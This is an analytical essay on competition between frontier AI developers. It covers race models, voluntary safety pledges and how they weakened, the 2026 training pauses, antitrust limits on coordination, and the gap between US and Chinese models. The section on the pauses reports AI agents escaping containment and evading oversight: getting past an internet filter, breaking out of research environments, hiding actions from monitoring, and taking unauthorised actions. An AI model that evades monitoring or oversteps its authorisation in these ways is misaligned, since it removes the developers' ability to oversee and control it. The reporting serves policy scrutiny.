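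Armstrong and colleagues' result is compatible with the assurance game, in which information makes people safer, because the two involve different kinds of information. Players in an assurance game need to know what a rival is doing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' result is about knowing how strong a rival is. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company is following its safety rules without revealing how good its next model will be.

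### When a rule does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows how a safety rule can make developers worse off. In its model, developers race over several rounds towards a large prize. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy successful strategies, and some start out safe and then imitate their rival's last move.

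Suppose the prize is near and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if they avoid a setback. Developers are then better off all being unsafe than all being safe if the chance of a setback is below 33 percent.

The chance of a setback must be much higher before safe behaviour spreads without a rule. Two developers who behave alike split the prize, while an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe rival. If a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival, safety is the better strategy only when the chance of a setback exceeds 78 percent.

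| Chance of a setback | What is best for developers together | What they do without a rule | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

When the prize is far away, earnings along the way matter more, and safe strategies do better without help. Here too, Han and colleagues find conditions under which governments should encourage risk-taking.

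These results give opponents of early rules a precise version of their argument, but it fits ordinary products better than frontier models. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the unsafe developer. The results also hold when other racers share the damage, but welfare is still the racers' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone outside the race. A 30 percent risk may be a reasonable gamble for the industry when a company could lose its investment, but it plainly isn't when the result could be an epidemic.

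#### Spending safety on speed

Safety improvements can also lead developers to take more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deploying risky technologies. Suppose a powerful system has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, so both sides use a weaker one with a 5 percent chance. If researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 15 percent, both sides may switch to it, tripling the risk they run.

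The effect isn't inevitable, since a large enough improvement reduces the total risk even after everyone switches. The effect matters most when competitors are still holding back from their riskiest technology, as they would be under a policy of pacing.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a competitor in second place can be especially dangerous. If it is close enough to have a chance and strongly dislikes losing, it will cut corners to catch up, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in people who played a simplified race. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choice. These results suggest that attitudes to risk alone don't explain the choice, though a laboratory game can't show how a board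 of directors would behave.

### Could companies pace themselves?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take up Amodei's proposal and ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a race. If the more capable model gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

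A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at the lower rate β. If both firms' capabilities start equal to each other and to the level of safety, the outcome depends on the hazard of racing, which measures how quickly a race would lead to disaster. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples.

| Hazard of racing | What can last | Hazard in the example |
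|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing | Above 1 |

In the middle range of hazard, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. At higher hazards, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

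At low hazards there isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would rather race than pace, though the public might prefer that they pace. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. So there can be a case for a law even when firms face no dilemma among themselves.

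Two features of the model weaken the case for relying on voluntary pacing. First, if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Amodei thinks safety work is already behind. Second, if rivals see a new AI model only when a firm releases it, the firm can build up a lead before they respond. In the middle range, firms then keep pacing themselves only if the delay before release is short enough.

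A duty to disclose internal models might therefore help companies slow down without a law that limits their speed. California's confidential reports on internal risk wouldn't do this, because rivals never see them.

#### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule would add to one laboratory's restraint. In the model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

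A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. The second term comes from the contest between them, where κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the laboratories would accept the delay for only 0.25 percent, because all of them share the hazard and none loses its place.

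| Policy | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One adopts the common rule's research share alone | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint reduces risk by only 27 percent as much as the unlimited common rule would. Its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The common rule is close to a moratorium on capability research, which would get just 0.06 percent of computing power.

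Gan also tests what happens if every laboratory must spend more on safety, with no limit on its speed. Raising the safety share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The laboratories respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research, up from 50 percent, which offsets some of the benefit. This is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. Gan therefore doubts that audits alone would slow the race.

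These figures depend on a circular step. Gan chooses κ, which sets how strongly the prize drives AI companies, so that laboratories in the model spend half their computing power on research, rather than measuring it. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, only a very strong contest can explain why they would go so fast. Laboratories that thought the danger was small would need a much weaker contest to go at that speed. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes a smaller part of the gap between racing and the common rule. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, though he argues that the chance should be higher during a full-speed takeoff.

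#### How many companies?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off on average. Sacks's argument that frightened companies will stop by themselves fails in that case.

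Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe also rise with the number of laboratories, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four. Mergers might therefore reduce the risk of a race while concentrating power further.

Gan identifies openness as an alternative. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, companies would keep some research private and publish the rest late, and foreign rivals would read it too. The result gives some support to Zuckerberg's preference for spreading powerful AI, but only for a degree of openness that no frontier company practises.

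### Doubtful assumptions

Most race models treat safety as a cost with no commercial return. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several companies build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the model provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The assumption that safety brings no commercial return is therefore more reasonable for a frontier developer than for a company selling a chatbot built on that developer's model.

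The idea of a single winner is harder to defend. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company that enters a market later can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. They think AI could be a perpetual race to stay ahead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise criticises the focus on winner-takes-all races, because several advanced AI systems may coexist.

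A developer minds losing less if the runner-up can still do good business. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this means lower enmity (*e*). With a lead of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe once enmity is 0.2 or less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar quantity for the winner's advantage in a race between two countries. But recursive self-improvement could make a small lead decisive, so the assumption that the winner takes all may become more realistic when developers are most tempted to rush.

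Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead each one is. Public benchmarks cover released models, but companies may be using better ones internally. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may cut back on safety for no reason.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists a less obvious limitation, which Fudenberg and Koh's model shares. In both models, safety knowledge grows at a rate that the competitors can't change. Real developers decide how many people and chips to assign to safety, so a pause would be more valuable than the models imply if it moved capability researchers to safety work, and less valuable if it only reduced revenue and the safety budget with it.

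### Cooperation and the race to the top

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, thought companies could sometimes overcome the problem themselves. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, or a developer's belief that its rival will be careful. The other four correspond to the rows of the payoff table at the start of this section:

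- a large shared gain if both are careful
- little to gain from going fast alone
- a large shared loss if both go fast
- little to lose from being careful alone

Companies can change some of these payoffs without a law. In the assurance game, a developer did better by being careful only if its rival was more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. Raising the payoff for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5 would lower that threshold to 33 percent. A promise that lapses when rivals don't match it could have this effect, because it limits what the company loses by going first.

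Askell and colleagues also recommend joint research, more outside oversight and incentives to meet safety standards. They would correct mistaken beliefs about AI development too, since a company that assumes its rivals care only about profit may help make that true. But they also give reasons for caution, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and have little reason to pay for the safety of people who never use it.

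Amodei's "race to the top" is a theory of how one company could change the payoffs for its rivals. Hiring is one part of it. He also argues that rivals can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them, that customers and the press sometimes reward good practices, and that detailed public risk analyses improve society's oversight. He thinks a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead. By "race to the top" he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

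The idea fits easily into Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose better recruits and loyal customers restore a quarter of the speed a company loses to safety. The rival then gains less by neglecting safety, and in the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If recruits and customers restore half of the lost speed, the leader can be completely safe without any law. Amodei says these forces are "very strong", but his evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and nobody has measured how much speed they restore.

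Published safety techniques may do less good than Amodei hopes if rivals use the added safety as a reason to go faster. Companies also gain more from some safety practices than others. Better testing can make a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell. A waiting period gives customers nothing they can use, so any gain in staff and reputation would have to make up for the entire lost lead. Some researchers would probably prefer to work for a company that waited, but Amodei evidently doesn't expect that to be enough, since he wants the waiting period written into law.

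## What companies did with their voluntary promises

If competition defeats voluntary restraint, AI companies should keep the promises that are easy to keep and drop those that could make them fall behind. They have made both kinds since 2023, and outsiders have scored some of them. Until early 2026, the results mostly fit that prediction. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays to their most advanced models, Anthropic while a major rival kept releasing its own. The prediction has a harder time explaining those delays.

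### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Another eight companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, guard model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

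Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two team members independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the full team settled the rest.

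The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. So the companies competing hardest had the best records, at least by this measure. Part of the gap probably exists because some of the promises make little sense for a company that doesn't develop its own models.

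The differences between promises are more informative.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
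| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer showed that they had done things that cost money and attract no customers. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on guarding model weights, for an average of 17 percent. (The paper also prints 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may have kept quiet about how it protects its weights because a thief could use the information, or it may have briefed officials privately. High scores can also mislead. The promise to label AI-generated sound and images scored 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, which was still higher than the score for any other promise.

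The study also has limited bearing on slowing deployment, because none of the eight promises required a company to hold back a model that did badly in tests.

### A pledge to stop if necessary

Twenty companies signed the commitments drawn up for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. If they couldn't, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). By November 2025, eight of the companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

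In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but that only partly explains the low scores, since a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

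The grades measure what companies promised, not what they did, and vague promises are hard to break. Under most of the frameworks, a company "may consider" major steps such as pausing, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders could decide without the internal safety group meant to advise them. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

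Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Such a company might accept a danger because a rival's model already posed it. If every company reasoned this way, they could all lower their standards together without any of them appearing reckless by comparison.

### How the pledges weakened

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety thresholds. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

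Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many other companies' policies. It originally sorted AI models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The policy passed one real test in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted that Anthropic had kept to the policy so far, but that the company judged its own compliance and faced no outside penalty for a breach.

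By the time of the same release, a promise Anthropic made in 2023 had disappeared. The company had said it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", meaning that it would set the rules for its fourth level of danger before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the third level while the fourth was still undefined. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that it had capability thresholds for the fourth level, though it had not published the detailed warning tests it originally promised.

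The larger change came with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the new version, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only while it has a significant lead, and may go ahead if a competitor is close behind. In a headline at the time, Semafor described the company as easing its restrictions "to avoid slowing development".

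A conditional promise can make it less risky for a company to go first, but Anthropic's pledge to delay lapses when the leading developers are close together, which is when the danger is generally highest in race models. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, using information about unreleased AI models that outsiders don't have.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their pledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that all four companies had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached", in some cases citing what competitors might do. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).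 The reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, had warned against expecting these frameworks to stay fixed. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared them to the early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He thought waiting for rigorous rules could take decades, and that critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

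That is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to redesign its safety levels, since Anthropic wrote the first version when it could only guess what later models would be like. It doesn't work well as a defence of dropping the pledge to pause, because a rival's progress affects how much Anthropic would lose by waiting, not whether its own model is safe. California's SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, since companies can still rewrite their frameworks.

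### The pauses of 2026

Over the next few months, companies held something back in at least seven cases, although a sceptic could reasonably have predicted from this evidence that no leading company would do so once the race got close.

| What the company did | Trigger | Length | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos from the public | Fear of misuse | February to June | Anyone, for the release; only Anthropic, for the lead it gave up |
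| OpenAI paused some training in August | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic paused some training in the summer | Unauthorised actions by its own models | Several weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators from METR |
| OpenAI paused most work on its top models in September | A model's escape onto the internet | 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No fixed end | Anyone, for the missing release; only OpenAI, for the tests |
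| Anthropic delayed its next training run | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks | Anthropic and its embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic barred new models from capability research | No incident | 14 days per model | Embedded evaluators, if they can see usage records |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. The company's September post *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI has not quantified the cost.

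The September pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted on 1 October.

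OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and now bars all internet access when training frontier models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Even such a short period can evidently be useful if a company knows what it is looking for. The result is also some evidence that containment needed more work and that OpenAI could do much of it quickly.

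Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

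OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a launch over a fault it found before customers had the model. The Wall Street Journal said, in a report that Reuters relayed on 28 September, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The company presumably lost sales, though a model that ignores its instructions might not have sold well anyway.

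#### Anthropic

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, then its most capable model, from February to June. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic. If he is right, no other act of restraint that year set a company back as far. The delay began in the same month as version 3.0 of the scaling policy and is consistent with it, because the new policy still promises delay only when the company is several months ahead. But Anthropic could still use the model in-house, so the delay to frontier research may have been much smaller. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

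Anthropic's summer pause, like both of OpenAI's, followed a failure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped building new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning. The criteria make this pause more credible than one with a preset end date, but Anthropic set them and judged whether the teams had met them. METR's evaluators were inside the company from 12 August and might have been able to check those judgments.

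The delay to the next training run is better documented than the others because Anthropic disclosed it to investors. On 26 October it filed the prospectus (S-1) for its stock market listing. In the section on risks, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A false statement in a prospectus can bring heavy legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. But outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when the run begins.

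In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the run had slipped from November to January and that the company was also using the time to improve the model's alignment. He said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already transferred, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The loss of research time is probably less than six weeks, because Amodei also noted that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

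Part of the motive was commercial. Stolen weights would let a rival use a model that Anthropic had paid to train, so even a company that cared only about profit might have delayed the run to protect them. This supports David Sacks's argument that frightened companies have their own reasons to slow down. It also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would make sacrifices for public safety.

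The 14-day rule brings Anthropic no such benefit, but it sets research back by only about a week, even if the new model would double the company's speed. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone recording which jobs used the new model, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety work. Amodei would probably accept much of this criticism. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

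### An accord with deadlines but no penalties

The federal government has tried to turn some of these practices into a shared promise. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee to review its compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported.

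On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls on alignment and on models that enter other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

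This improves on the 2023 promises, which had no deadlines and no system for checking whether companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done within about six months of making a promise. The accord provides for an auditor, but the White House statement, as CNA reports it, does not require the auditor's findings to be made public. If the findings stay private, outsiders will be able to confirm little more than that a company hired an auditor. The Illinois audit law, by contrast, requires a published summary.

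None of these measures limits how fast a company may train or release models, so the signatories could meet every deadline without slowing down. The controls might still have helped in July, because they are meant to stop models from entering systems without authorization, which is how the attack on Hugging Face happened.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

An agreement that did slow companies down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Competitors break it most clearly when they fix prices or agree to produce less. An agreement to improve their products more slowly has a similar effect on customers, who pay for a worse model than they would have gotten if the companies had competed.

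Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that companies can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition is itself harmful. The argument that competition between AI companies causes a race to the bottom is a claim of this kind, though it may be well founded.

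A company may legally slow down on its own, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. Courts also tend to treat shared technical standards more leniently than agreements on output. The legal risk begins when competitors promise one another to hold back, as Amodei suggested in September. He acknowledged this, calling some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

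On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and three times their losses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on executives' public statements and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

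The evidence for an agreement varies in strength. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within nine hours of its publication. But Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the details still needed work. Praising an idea does not commit anyone to carrying it out, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs who allege an agreement to point to more than similar behavior by rivals.

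Other statements help the plaintiffs more. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. OpenAI had been more cautious in June, when it wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must settle the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

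A suit like this can discourage cooperation even if the companies win, because their lawyers will advise them to avoid conversations that might reveal what a rival is prepared to do. In an assurance game, that information could be enough to make both sides careful.

Congress could solve the problem by making an exception, as it has in similar cases. The Defense Production Act protects companies that join voluntary agreements sponsored by the government, and officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. If a waiver for AI covered only discussions of safety, an agreement on the pace of development could still be illegal. If it also covered pace, regulators would need some way to stop companies from using it to protect their profits.

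Antitrust law therefore weakens Sacks's dare to Anthropic and OpenAI to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. Each company can lawfully do so alone, but it would risk losing ground to rivals. Promising to do it together would protect them from that risk but could violate antitrust law.

### Restraint with no rival to match it

The three pauses in training that followed an incident are weak evidence about the effects of competition. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's system has to find out how, whatever its rivals are doing, and it risks lawsuits and angry customers if it doesn't. The pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and each ended when the company decided it had fixed the problem.

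Restraint before an incident is better evidence, because a less careful company could have gone ahead. Holding back Mythos and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra are both examples. Anthropic's delay of a training run is a less clear case. Amodei says no incident prompted it, but in the prospectus that disclosed the delay, the company also reported that four of its models had escaped from test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. After that summer's failures, the company had good reason to expect another.

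Anthropic's delay is also the best example of a company holding back when a rival did not. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic announced its delay anyway. In a simple prisoner's dilemma it would have had no reason to delay, which suggests that staff, customers, investors or the company's own fear of an accident influenced the decision.

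Companies may not have had to give up much for their promises. Anthropic kept releasing products while it called for a slowdown. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before its stock market listing. It then paused the general release of new frontier models until it could get better at detecting misuse. On the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors approved, but they clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

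So far, competition seems to have done more to shorten companies' delays than to prevent them. The longest delay with a known end held back a release for about four months. The longest delay to training is six weeks, while Amodei thinks safety research could use an extra year or two. He has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if the safeguards aren't ready by January. An extension would be a harder test than the first six weeks because it would reduce whatever lead the company has left.

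## Would slowing hand the lead to China?

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back a training run, but Congress could make both companies wait. It has no such power over DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba. The geopolitical argument against slowing starts from that difference:

1. Chinese developers are so close behind that they would catch up if American developers slowed down.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down as well.
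3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that slowing avoids.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true, and whether the first is true depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei takes the argument seriously enough to oppose a pause, but he claims in his September essay that coordinated pacing could give safety researchers more time without the United States losing its lead.

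### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites another Epoch estimate, which sorts models by country. The table also includes Amodei's figure (reported by Freedom Bunker) and the figure President Trump gave reporters in September (from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

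| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on many benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, by release date | About 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
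| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models and American frontier companies | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | Not specified | "At least a year" |

Epoch's four-month figure probably understates the American lead. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would bring Epoch's four months close to CAISI's eight. But private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them well.

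Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that CAISI's result also depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. Both CAISI and Epoch give every model the same simple tools, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding programs.

Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. American companies often use their best models in-house for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch's seven. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted in June that China would have a model as good as Claude Mythos before the end of the year. If a Chinese company managed it in December, for example, it would be six months behind the public release of Mythos but ten months behind the date when Anthropic began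 holding it back.

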